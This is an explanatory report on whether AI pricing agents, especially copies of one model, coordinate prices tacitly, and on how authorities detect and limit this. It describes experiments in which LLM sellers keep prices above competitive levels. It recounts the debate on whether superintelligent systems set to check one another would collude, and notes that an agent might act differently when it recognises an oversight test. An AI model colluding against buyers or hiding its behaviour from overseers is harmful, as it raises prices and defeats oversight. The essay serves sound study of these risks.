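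People who were trying to match one another mostly chose Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, even though the experimenters had shuffled the list. Two copies with that habit will match if they see the options in the same order and probably fail if they don't, so even a trivial difference in information can prevent coordination. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model whose reasoning effort users can adjust, often wrote increasingly long arguments and then chose the first option anyway. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people would expect others to say 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

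Players in both studies had no reason to cheat, because a player who knew what its partner would choose would want to choose the same thing. The studies test whether agents can settle on a target, which was one of the things talking helped sellers do in the laboratory markets. Fonseca and Normann's silent sellers needed more than a target, because a seller who charged 100 risked losing every customer.

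### Copies that make the same mistakes

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, provide a purer example of habit, since their agents had no reason to match at all. Ten agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, placed bets on the right answers to two-option questions. The questions tested common misconceptions, so the agents weren't forecasting future events. A group of forecasters is useful because one member's mistakes can cancel out another's. With N agents and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the group is worth

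N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.70, so ten agents were worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding agents barely helped, because with this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent on its own at 70.2%.

The correlation between model families was lower, at 0.40, so ten agents from different families would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimization, a training step in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Developers use such training to make models more helpful, and it may make copies more alike as a side effect.

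With an error rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.70, two agents would give the same answer to a two-option question about 87% of the time. That is well above 5/7, but it does not show whether either agent would treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. Copies that set prices could likewise misjudge demand in the same direction. Their prices would then move together without a collusive scheme, and any copy might start undercutting the others once it noticed that doing so was profitable.

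### Telling a model that it faces itself

A better test of the 5/7 argument needs a temptation to cheat and a player who believes it faces a copy. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) came close to this with a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and could put any of them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly. A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so it earns more by contributing nothing. But if both players contribute everything, each earns 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

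For a single round in which a player contributes everything or nothing, the calculation used for the prisoner's dilemma gives 8 + 8p for contributing and 18 − 8p for keeping the points. Contributing is better if p exceeds 0.625. A selfish model that believed it faced a copy, and treated its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, should therefore contribute a great deal.

Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing against "another AI agent" and others that they were playing against themselves. The second claim was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when told it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same instructions.

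| Study and instructions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, common good | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Study 1, neutral | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Study 1, own payoff | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Study 2, common good | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Study 2, neutral | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Study 2, own payoff | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

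The third row looks like superrationality. All four models, told to maximize their own payoff, gave two or three points more when they thought they faced themselves. But models told to put the common good first gave less in that situation, which superrationality can't explain. Long and Teplica suggest that those models may have become wary of being exploited.

Most of the effect disappeared in the second study, where the experimenters reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models each round whom they were facing, and no longer asked them to explain their reasoning before contributing. Any of these changes could be responsible. If removing the explanations was responsible, models may need to write out the argument before they can act on it, but nobody has tested that change separately. Even in the first study, the models seldom wrote about what it meant to play against themselves.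 Some remarked that both players had similar reasoning abilities, but this could equally mean that they expected a capable opponent to retaliate. The game lasted 20 rounds, so ordinary reciprocity could explain the effect.

Only the third study used real copies, in groups of four. When the models were instructed to maximize their own payoff, Qwen3 gave as much as 2.5 points more per round if it was told that it was playing against copies of itself. Llama 4 gave less, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. When the models were instructed to favor the common good, Sonnet gave as much as 2.5 points more, the opposite of what it had done in the first study.

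These results show that a model's name in the instructions can change how much it cooperates, but whether it cooperates more or less depends on the model and the wording. It would be hard to base a price-fixing scheme on such an inconsistent effect. A one-round pricing game would be a cleaner test. Some agents would face real copies of themselves and others would not, and only half of each group would know which they faced. These studies, whose models mostly date from 2025 or earlier, didn't include such a test.

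### Would more capable systems find a way?

AI safety researchers have debated whether people could safely use several superintelligent systems to check one another's work, since the checks would be worthless if the systems colluded.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that developers can make collusion among AI systems very unlikely. Collusion is easiest for a few similar systems with a shared history and a common goal. Developers can instead use many systems that differ in their training, information and tasks, give them no memory of earlier dealings, and reward them for exposing one another's errors. Every member of a conspiracy would then have to rely on partners it can't predict. Drexler thinks anyone who rejects such promising designs because smart systems would collude anyway should offer something close to a proof.

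Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't expect a proof on either side. He grants that some possible group of twenty superintelligences would contain a defector. But he thinks it is rash for people to assume they can design a situation in which all twenty would do better by cooperating and yet fail to cooperate. The systems could predict one another and cooperate whenever they expected enough cooperation in return. They might also find a method that no human has considered.

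The two positions are partly about different cases. A market with two sellers that run on the same model has almost none of the features Drexler relies on, because the agents are few, are as similar as agents can be, and interact every day. A market with eight sellers that run on different models and see different data is closer to what he has in mind, and it would be closer still if sellers gained by reporting one another. Even if Drexler is right about large and varied groups, his argument gives little reason to think that two copies of one model would fail to coordinate.

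The experimental evidence is mixed. In Ballestero and colleagues' games, reasoning models were much better than other models at giving different answers, and they relied less on habit when they had to match. If that trend continues, difficulty taking different roles may not limit capable agents for long. But GPT-oss did not coordinate better when it reasoned for longer, and Oesterheld and colleagues' networks cooperated only after being trained for it.

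Greater intelligence also doesn't determine which decision rule an agent follows. Lewis understood the argument for cooperating with a replica as well as anyone, and he would still have taken the thousand dollars. The choice a copy of an advanced model makes in his position may depend less on its intelligence than on how its developers trained it to treat evidence about itself.

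## Sellers that rely on the same AI model

Copies of an AI model can end up favoring high prices even if none of them reasons about the others. This can happen when a developer retrains the model on the profits sellers earned from its advice, although each seller who follows the advice would earn more by undercutting. Cao and Hu (2026), in *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, work out when this happens in a market with two sellers. They published the first version in January 2026 as *LLM Collusion* and revised it in June. The new title fits better because the sellers they study neither talk nor respond to each other's prices.

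### One adviser for two sellers

In each round, sellers A and B charge either a high or a low price. Their profits depend on a number r between 1 and 2, which measures how attractive the high price is. For r = 1.5, the profits are as follows, with A's first:

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges the high price | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| A charges the low price | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

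A earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever B does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. For other values of r, the gain from undercutting is 2 − r.

Both sellers ask the same AI model which price to charge, and both follow its advice. In each round, the model favors the same price for both sellers, which is the high price with probability θ (the model's leaning) and the low price otherwise. Each seller is independently advised to charge the favored price with probability ρ (the model's fidelity) and the other price otherwise. With a leaning of 0.5 and a fidelity of 0.85, both sellers get high-price advice in 37% of rounds (0.5 × 0.85² + 0.5 × 0.15²). Both get low-price advice in another 37%, and they get different advice in the rest.

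After a number of rounds, the developer retrains the model on the results, which moves the leaning toward whichever advice earned the higher average profit. In the example, high-price advice earns an average of 2.62 and low-price advice 2.38, so the leaning rises. Yet any seller advised to set the high price would have earned 0.5 more by ignoring the advice.

High-price advice looks good because a seller who receives it usually has a rival who received it too. The seller benefits from the rival's high price without having caused it. Lewis refused to count that kind of benefit when he considered playing against his replica, but a training procedure that compares average results will include it.

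### The fidelity threshold

In this game, a seller earns 2, plus r if its rival charges the high price, minus 2 − r if it charges the high price itself. High-price advice therefore does better on average when

r × [P(rival high, given own advice high) − P(rival high, given own advice low)] > 2 − r.

The difference in brackets measures how much a seller's own advice reveals about its rival's. It is largest at a leaning of 0.5, where it equals (2ρ − 1)². High-price advice can therefore come out ahead only if

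(2ρ − 1)² > (2 − r)/r, or ρ > ½ × [1 + √((2 − r)/r)].

For r = 1.5, the threshold is about 0.79. At a fidelity of 0.70, high-price advice earns less than low-price advice (2.37 versus 2.63), even at the most favorable leaning. Retraining then lowers the leaning, whatever its starting value, until the model leans only toward the low price.

Above the threshold, the starting leaning decides the outcome. With a fidelity of 0.85, a leaning that starts below about 0.15 falls to zero, and one that starts above that settles at about 0.85. When the leaning is very low, most high-price recommendations are mistakes, and the rival usually undercuts the seller who follows one. The leaning doesn't rise to 1 because a seller who gets a mistaken low-price recommendation earns 3.5 against a rival charging the high price. When the leaning settles at about 0.85, sellers charge the high price 74% of the time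 and earn 74% of the extra profit from full coordination. With perfect fidelity, both sellers always get the same advice, and any starting leaning above zero ends in full coordination.

Firms may raise fidelity without thinking about their rivals. LLMs have a temperature setting that controls how random their answers are, and Cao and Hu point out that firms tend to turn it down for pricing because they want consistent answers.

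### Rare retraining

A developer that retrains after every few rounds has only a few noisy results to learn from. A run of bad luck can then push the leaning below 0.15, after which it tends to keep falling. If the developer waits longer, the averages are more reliable and this happens less often. Cao and Hu simulated each retraining schedule 20 times, with r = 1.5, a fidelity of 0.85 and a starting leaning of 0.5. High prices prevailed in 15% of the simulations when the developer retrained after every round, 70% when it retrained every 4 rounds, 95% every 16 rounds and 100% every 64 rounds.

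If the leaning starts below the critical value, rare retraining instead makes low prices more certain. Cao and Hu think the leaning is more likely to start high, because business texts describe the profits from coordinated pricing at length. They cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden in which LLMs cooperated 98% of the time when the instructions presented a game as a real business situation, and 37% when they presented it as imaginary.

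The feedback could take a very long time to matter. The simulations cover 1,000 retrainings, and Cao and Hu put major model releases six to twelve months apart, so that many would take at least 500 years. Cao and Hu chose the size of each step for convenience, so the simulations don't predict how fast the feedback would work. But for firms that use today's models, a model's leaning at release probably matters much more than how later retraining changes it.

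### What Cao and Hu assume

Nobody has observed this feedback loop in a market. Cao and Hu assume that the developer can see both sellers' prices and profits, or at least signs of them, and that retraining rewards profitable advice. They also assume that sellers follow the advice, though sometimes ignoring it has the same effect as lower fidelity.

The result depends mostly on the shared inclination. If the model drew a new inclination for each seller's request, low-price advice would always earn more. A low temperature doesn't restore the link between the answers if the two sellers send in different sales figures. Something in both requests, such as market news, would have to move both answers together. Cao and Hu leave out such context and say that including it could produce different advice for different sellers.

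The June version concludes that anything that loosens the link between the AI model's leaning and the sellers' prices, including a wider choice of AI providers, favors competition. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result in a different economic model, where consumers do worse as firms' algorithms become more correlated. Both results are theoretical, so experiments are needed to find out which kinds of similarity matter for actual agents.

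### Copies with different aims or information

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varies one difference between sellers at a time. Most of the agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter open model that imitates the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They sold in the same kind of market as Fish and colleagues' agents, with a competitive price of $1.47 and a joint-profit price of $1.92. Each agent's instructions gave it a discount factor of either 0.95 (patient) or zero (short-sighted). Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early once the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

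| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient copies | $1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| One patient copy, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Two patient copies, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Two short-sighted copies | $1.47 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Patient LLM and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | 0.07 |
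| Patient LLM and a Q-learner that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |
| Large and small LLM, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |

The two short-sighted copies provide the best evidence about correlated choice. A seller that cares only about the current round has no reason to fear a price war, but superrationality would still give it a reason to keep its price high against a copy. These copies charged the competitive price. This doesn't refute superrationality, because they had no particular reason to think they faced a copy, but it suggests that running on the same model is not enough to keep prices high.

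In theory, a short-sighted partner should drive the price down to the competitive level. But in the run the study describes, the patient copy held its price at about $1.65 even though its rival charged $1.60. If one seller charges $1.65, the other's most profitable price in a single round is about $1.55, so a patient seller can raise the other's price without any coordination.

The theory behind the data experiment is that a seller will undercut if its rival is unlikely to notice. Let m be the probability that it does notice. With this market's profits at the joint-profit price, after an undercut and under competition, keeping the high price pays when

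δ ≥ 0.074/(0.074 + 0.115m).

The threshold discount factor is 0.39 if the rival notices every cut and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. Agents with a discount factor of 0.95 could therefore have held the joint-profit price even with very poor monitoring. The agent with less data could have noticed every cut, because demand had no random element and its sales at an unchanged price could only drop if its rival cut its price. In the run described, that agent stayed at $1.60. The other agent tried $1.65, got no response, and settled at $1.55 to take some of the first agent's customers. The price fell as the theory predicts, but apparently because the agent with less data made little use of the information it had.

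Other experiments also find that prices depend on the information agents receive. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran pairs of LLM agents in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, kept prices above cost. When agents received only summaries and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, prices drifted to the competitive level. They then changed these features separately in a market with milder competition, with five runs each. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history lowered prices most, though results varied widely between runs. Agents that saw full histories and the rival's prices wrote about their rival in at least 96% of their notes, compared with at most 6% for agents that saw neither.

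The Q-learners had trained against other Q-learners before they were paired with the LLM. They jumped between prices and didn't respond when the LLM held its price steady. In one run, the LLM kept its price at $1.59 to encourage cooperation, then matched its rival's $1.51. These pairs never converged, so their figures in the table are the lower of the two prices in round 1,000, which understates what the average customer paid.

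A repeat with GPT-5-mini complicates the claim that differences between sellers weaken collusion. Over five runs each, two patient copies charged $2.31, a patient and a short-sighted copy charged $2.00, and a pair with unequal data charged $2.09. The study counts the lower prices as weaker collusion, but all three are above the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit. If both sellers charge $2.31, they earn only about 14% of the extra profit a monopolist would make, because too many customers leave. At $2.00 they earn about 96% of it. The mismatched pairs may therefore have colluded more profitably than the matched one.

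### A large model, a small one and four unrelated ones

Replacing one copy with a model less than half its size barely changed the price, which was 21% above the competitive level instead of 22%, although the sellers took 458 rounds to converge instead of 195. The small change in price suggests that similarity was not what kept prices high.

The experimenters believe that the difference in size made the larger model the leader and the smaller one the follower. In the first 344 rounds of one run, the larger model changed its price 48 times and the smaller one 83 times, gradually settling near the larger one's price. But the larger model then moved to $1.75 while the smaller one stayed at $1.80 or more, which earned the larger one at least 15% more profit. Unlike BP in Perth, it didn't lose customers by leading, so "leader" describes it only loosely. The result shows that sellers don't need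 models of equal size to coordinate, but it is weak evidence about unrelated models, since both of these imitate DeepSeek-R1.

Lee compared markets of four sellers using the same model with markets that mixed unrelated models, either two sellers on each of two models or one seller on each of four. On average, sellers captured 31% of a monopolist's extra profit in the mixed markets and 40% in the same-model markets, a difference that is not statistically significant. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers captured 92%, more than four copies of either. Sellers using four different models captured only 2%. The evidence for the individual pairings is weak once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons, but the evidence for the four-model result is somewhat stronger.

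Copies of the same model can choose identical opening prices. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers opened at 2.50. Both prices are above 2.05, the price that maximizes joint profit, so prices usually fell at first, until the sellers stopped reacting to one another after about 30 rounds. Markets with a Gemini seller tended to start and settle higher. In four of the 20 markets with four Gemini copies, the price stayed at 3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Their shared habit had given them a common price without communication, but it was so high that each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit.

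Mixing models also changed who profited. When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and took a larger share of the profit. The Gemini sellers seldom responded, so the price gap lasted. GPT sellers kept adjusting their prices, which made the other sellers' prices less stable. Of the 100 markets with a GPT seller, 11 converged, compared with 102 of the 120 without one.

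Two other studies suggest that two sellers can collude without using the same model. Fish and colleagues report that their main findings hold when the two sellers use different pricing agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose work Lee reviews, tested pairs of sellers that chose quantities. They found that agents from different providers colluded about as much as copies of the same model did.

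### Three, four and five copies

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also added further patient copies to the market and reports prices 36% above the competitive level with three copies, 11% with four and 3% with five. All three percentages are measured from $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee gives a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers using the same demand formula, which yields 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five. The price that maximizes joint profit rises from $1.92 with two sellers to $2.10 with five.

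| Copies | Average price | Reported markup over $1.47 | Markup over the competitive price for that number of sellers | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Three copies charged exactly the joint-profit price for three sellers, which is also a round number and so an obvious focal point. Four copies took 542 rounds to converge, and five never did. The figure for five is again the lowest price in the last round, so the average was probably higher. Larger groups coordinated less well, but they did not return to competition, unlike the groups of four silent students in Fonseca and Normann's markets, which almost did.

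Using the same model had little effect by itself in these experiments. Pairs of copies did well when both cared about later profit and could see each other's prices, and two models of different sizes did nearly as well under those conditions. A firm chooses its agent's time horizon and data during setup, so two firms could match or differ on both, whether they use the same model or different AI providers. Cao and Hu's mechanism needs much closer agreement than this. These experiments don't test it because nobody retrained the agents on their results.

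### Telling agents not to collude

In one version of the GPT-5-mini experiments, the agents were told to avoid collusion, but not how. The average price charged by two patient copies fell from $2.31 to $1.04, just above the cost of $1. A patient copy paired with a short-sighted one also ended up near cost, at $1.05. Only the pair with unequal data stayed close to the competitive price, at $1.44.

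At $1.04, each seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, so a firm would have good reason to delete the instruction. The study notes that authorities would find it hard to check for it. The agents also seem to have overreacted. Two short-sighted copies of GPT-5-mini charged $1.05 even without the instruction, so this model may slide into a price war whenever its instructions give it no reason to keep prices up.

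Similar instructions had less effect in another study. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) put pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in Fish and colleagues' market. When the agents received the instructions that had produced the highest prices in Fish and colleagues' study, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices, but they remained above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level, and adding a third seller that set prices at random lowered them further.

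Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that banning collusion in the models' instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. One of their three models was GPT-5-mini, so the instruction's large effect in one market may not carry over to others, even for that model.

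## How much harm remains when there is nothing to confess

In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, outside enforcement restrained AI sellers better than instructions did. But an authority has to find a scheme before it can act against it. Explicit cartels leave messages, and their members may confess, whereas a tacit scheme leaves only a record of prices. Tacit schemes may still harm buyers less if they raise prices less or collapse sooner.

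### The break-even ratio

The expected harm from either kind of scheme is roughly

harm = f × o × d,

where f is how often such schemes form, o is the overcharge and d is how long they last. If both kinds form equally often, tacit coordination does less harm unless it outlasts the cartel by more than the ratio of the two overcharges.

Fonseca and Normann's markets provide both overcharges. Their competitive price is zero, so the selling price is also the overcharge.

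| Market | Price with talk | Price without talk | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 93.5 | 50.4 | 1.9 |
| Four sellers | 81.3 | 6.0 | 13.6 |
| Four sellers who had talked before | 89.0 | 67.0 | 1.3 |

Two sellers who coordinate without communicating would have to do so for almost twice as long as a two-seller cartel to cost buyers the same amount. Four sellers would need almost fourteen times as long as a four-seller cartel, but only a third longer if they had run a cartel together first.

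Fonseca and colleagues' quantity-setting markets give nearly the same ratios, about 2.0 for two sellers and 13 for four. Harrington and colleagues' pairs of identical sellers give 3.0. The ratio for four sellers is less precise than it looks because its denominator is a very small overcharge. If silent groups of four had overcharged by an average of 12 instead of 6, the ratio would halve.

The formula is exact in Fonseca and Normann's markets because buyers there purchase the same amount at any price up to 100. In most real markets, some customers stop buying when the price rises. Suppose firms A and B from the pricing example, with a competitive price of $40 and a joint-profit price of $100, face demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises. A tacit price of $70 has half the cartel's overcharge, so the simple ratio of cartel harm to tacit harm is 2. If harm means everything customers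 lose, including the value of purchases they give up, the ratio is 1.7. If it means only the value that nobody gets because those purchases don't happen, the ratio is 4. Someone who objects mainly to money passing from buyers to sellers therefore has more reason to worry about tacit schemes than someone who objects mainly to waste.

Petrol prices provide a rough comparison from real markets. Prices in the Québec cartel towns fell by 2.3 Canadian cents a litre when the calls stopped, and coordination in Perth added between 1.00 and 3.49 Australian cents. Ignoring the exchange rate, the break-even ratio is between 0.7 and 2.3. These are two selected cases studied with different methods, but even the upper figure is far below 13.6. Several large chains that see each other's prices every day may behave more like groups of two students than groups of four.

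### When tacit schemes form more often

Tacit schemes may form more often than cartels. A cartel needs somebody willing to make an illegal proposal and somebody willing to hear it. Sellers who just watch and match each other's prices risk no fine, so they can try this in every market where it might work. If tacit schemes form k times as often as cartels, the break-even ratio shrinks by a factor of k.

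| Market | Equally often | Twice as often | Five times as often | Ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Four sellers | 13.6 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Sellers who gain nothing from talk | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With two sellers, tacit schemes that are twice as common as cartels do more total harm even if they last slightly less time. The laboratory prices are averages over all markets, including those where coordination failed, so f has to count attempts. Counting only successful schemes would subtract the failures twice. The table leaves out former cartels because coordination that survives a cartel can't be more common than cartels.

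AI agents could raise both f and o. A firm that installs a pricing agent to maximise long-run profit has attempted tacit coordination, even if nobody at the firm thought of it that way. If the agents do as well without communicating as a cartel would, the overcharges are equal and the break-even ratio is one. The two patient copies in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* had a strength of 0.73. A cartel has no reason to exceed a strength of 1, so the break-even ratio for these agents is at most 1.4.

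Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found an even smaller gap in one case. They tested nine models in the market that Fish and colleagues used, without letting the sellers exchange messages. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sellers captured 98% of the extra profit a monopolist would earn, so communication could have added almost nothing. Pairs of GPT-5 sellers captured 56%. With three sellers, the shares fell to 36% and 27%. Five of the six open models earned less than the competitive profit in pairs. Together, the results suggest that a ratio near one is realistic for some pairs of agents but not yet for larger groups, though the three-seller results come from only six runs per model and vary widely between runs.

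At a ratio of one, banning communication between firms does not help buyers. The firms would have no reason to form a cartel, so fewer cartels would be prosecuted, but prices would stay the same.

### What a confession is worth

Much of the enforcement against real cartels depends on confessions. In a 2010 speech, Scott Hammond of the Justice Department said that American authorities had collected over $5 billion in antitrust fines since 1996, over 90% of it tied to investigations assisted by leniency applicants. The share of cases that begin with a confession may differ, because an applicant may come forward after an investigation has started, and a few very large cartels can account for most of the fines. In the European Union, too, most of the Commission's cartel decisions since the early 2000s have come from cases that began when a member asked for immunity.

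Some of these cartels would have come to light anyway, so neither figure measures how much harm leniency prevents. Miller (2009) tried to estimate leniency's effect in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, using the number of cartels the Justice Department uncovered before and after it made its leniency rules more generous in 1993. Discoveries rose at first and then fell below their old level, as expected if the rules expose existing cartels and discourage new ones. Miller's model implies that the rate of detection rose by 62% and the rate of formation fell by 59%. Nobody can count the undetected cartels, so both figures depend on the model. They are also much larger than the effects in the laboratory experiments where sellers could chat freely.

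If a cartel breaks down by itself at a rate of *a* per year and authorities catch it at a rate of *b* per year, it lasts 1/(*a* + *b*) years on average. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) puts the average life of a cartel at about five years across many studies, though some collapse within a year and others last for decades. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimates that before the 1993 reform, American authorities caught at most 13% to 17% of conspiracies in a given year.

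If the average cartel lasts five years and b is 0.15, then a is 0.05. Leniency raises b by 62%, to 0.243, and shortens the average life to 3.4 years, so a cartel would last about 1.5 times as long without leniency.

If authorities can't prosecute a tacit scheme at all, b is zero. If the scheme is also no more likely to fall apart than a cartel, it would last 20 years, or 5.9 times as long as a cartel under leniency. That is well above the break-even ratio of 1.9 for two sellers. The scheme could be three times as likely to fall apart as a cartel and still do as much harm. But if authorities caught fewer than about 7% of cartels a year before the reform, the tacit scheme's extra years would no longer make up for its lower overcharge.

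For four sellers, 5.9 is far below the break-even ratio of 13.6. If leniency also deters 59% of cartels but no tacit schemes, tacit schemes form 2.4 times as often and the break-even ratio drops to 5.6, close to 5.9. Fonseca and Normann's silent groups of four never had a scheme that could have lasted 20 years, so this isn't evidence that four silent sellers are as harmful as a cartel. The calculation does apply to four sellers who can coordinate in silence, such as the Perth chains or Lee's four copies of Claude, and their overcharge is much higher than 6.

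Leniency programs also expose fewer cartels than they used to. Applications have fallen in many countries since about 2015, and with fewer confessions, authorities have less of an advantage against explicit cartels.

### Looking for schemes in prices

An authority with no informant can run a statistical test for suspicious price patterns, which economists call a screen. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2006), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, studied firms that had rigged bids to supply fish to the American military. When the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16%, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices vary, more than tripled. They then looked for groups of petrol stations in Louisville with unusually steady prices and found none.

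Looking for steady prices would have been a poor way to detect coordination in Perth, because the weekly cycle kept prices moving constantly while margins grew. A screen for regular cycles would have caught it, but somebody would have had to know to look for them.

AI sellers create the opposite problem, because a screen for steady, parallel prices could flag them as colluding when they are not. Garra found that pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents kept their prices steady and close to each other's even when they were charging less than the competitive price. To distinguish these agents from colluding ones, an authority would have to estimate the competitive price, which experimenters can calculate.

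False alarms matter more when there is nothing to confess. Suppose that 5% of markets contain a scheme, and that a screen flags 90% of these and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 markets it flags 45 with a scheme and 95 without, so about two thirds of the flagged markets are innocent. If the target is a cartel, the authority can search offices and telephones, and the innocent firms lose some time and legal fees. But a search for tacit coordination will find nothing in either group, so the authority has to drop all 140 cases or act on prices alone, which would punish the innocent firms too.

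The European Commission is already searching for such patterns. An EU competition official told a conference in Washington that a large-scale exercise on pricing algorithms had turned up "some red flags", according to the news service MLex. The law firm Paul Weiss reports in its briefing *Enforcement on Algorithmic Pricing Starts to Bite in Europe* that the Commission has several confidential investigations under way and that Britain's competition authority has opened its first.

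Investigators could also copy a firm's AI seller and run a test on it like Tran and Yu's forced price cuts, which they can't do with a human manager. Lee and Park suggest this kind of test for oversight, but warn that it needs a lot of computing and that an agent might behave differently if it recognises the test. The test would also miss agents like those in Tran and Yu's study that kept prices high without punishing anyone.

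### RealPage and the limits on shared data

Sellers who share a pricing service leave more evidence than sellers who only watch each other, because the service keeps records and has staff who can testify. The leading case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government alleged that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords, that some of its features limited rent cuts, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competitors shared sensitive information.

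The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. Under its terms:

- RealPage's software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage has to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned prices between competing users.
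- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance, and RealPage has to cooperate in the government's case against landlords that used the software.

*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May 2026 that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice. WSOC-TV noted that RealPage didn't have to admit wrongdoing and that the state was still pursuing its own claims. The property manager Willow Bridge has since also settled, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*.

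Renters had brought a separate case in Tennessee against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court has approved settlements in that case too. They cover people who rented from landlords licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's official settlement site, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants deny the allegations. Because the main claims were settled, there is still no judgment on whether this kind of pricing broke the law.

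The duty to cooperate partly replaces a confession, because even if a landlord sent no message to any rival, RealPage knows what data each landlord supplied and how often each one followed the recommended rent. If two landlords each ran their own AI agent on public listings, there would be no such witness.

How much a limit on data lowers prices depends on what sellers can still see. Suppose rivals learn of a price cut only after L rounds. A seller that undercuts then takes the whole market for L rounds instead of one, and the condition for keeping to the high price becomes

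δ^L ≥ (n − 1)/n.

If sellers set prices monthly and interest is 1% a month, δ¹² is 0.89, so a year's delay cuts the maximum number of sellers who could hold the joint-profit price from about a hundred to eight. In theory, the delay protects tenants in a city with dozens of landlords but not in a town with three. But landlords also see advertised rents and their own vacancies, and the settlement lets them keep using both.

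Limiting data seems to affect AI sellers more than the theory predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, hiding a rival's prices from one of two copies of an AI seller weakened coordination by more than two thirds, even though that copy could have detected any price cut from its own sales. But a shop can't show its prices to customers while hiding them from competitors, so limiting data works best where firms negotiate prices privately.

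The limits make forecasts less accurate for honest landlords. If a large employer leaves a city, software that can estimate effects only for a whole state will be slow to reflect the change, and landlords may keep rents too high as easily as too low. The harm to them seems modest, since they can still use their own data and any public data.

### California's rule on common algorithms

Two bills amended California's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, with effect from 1 January 2026. One of them, Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325), deals with pricing algorithms. The Act now expressly forbids using or distributing a "common" pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and separately forbids coercing users into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. According to another law firm's briefing, Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic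 Pricing* (2026), an algorithm is "common" if it has at least two users and uses competitors' data to recommend or influence prices.

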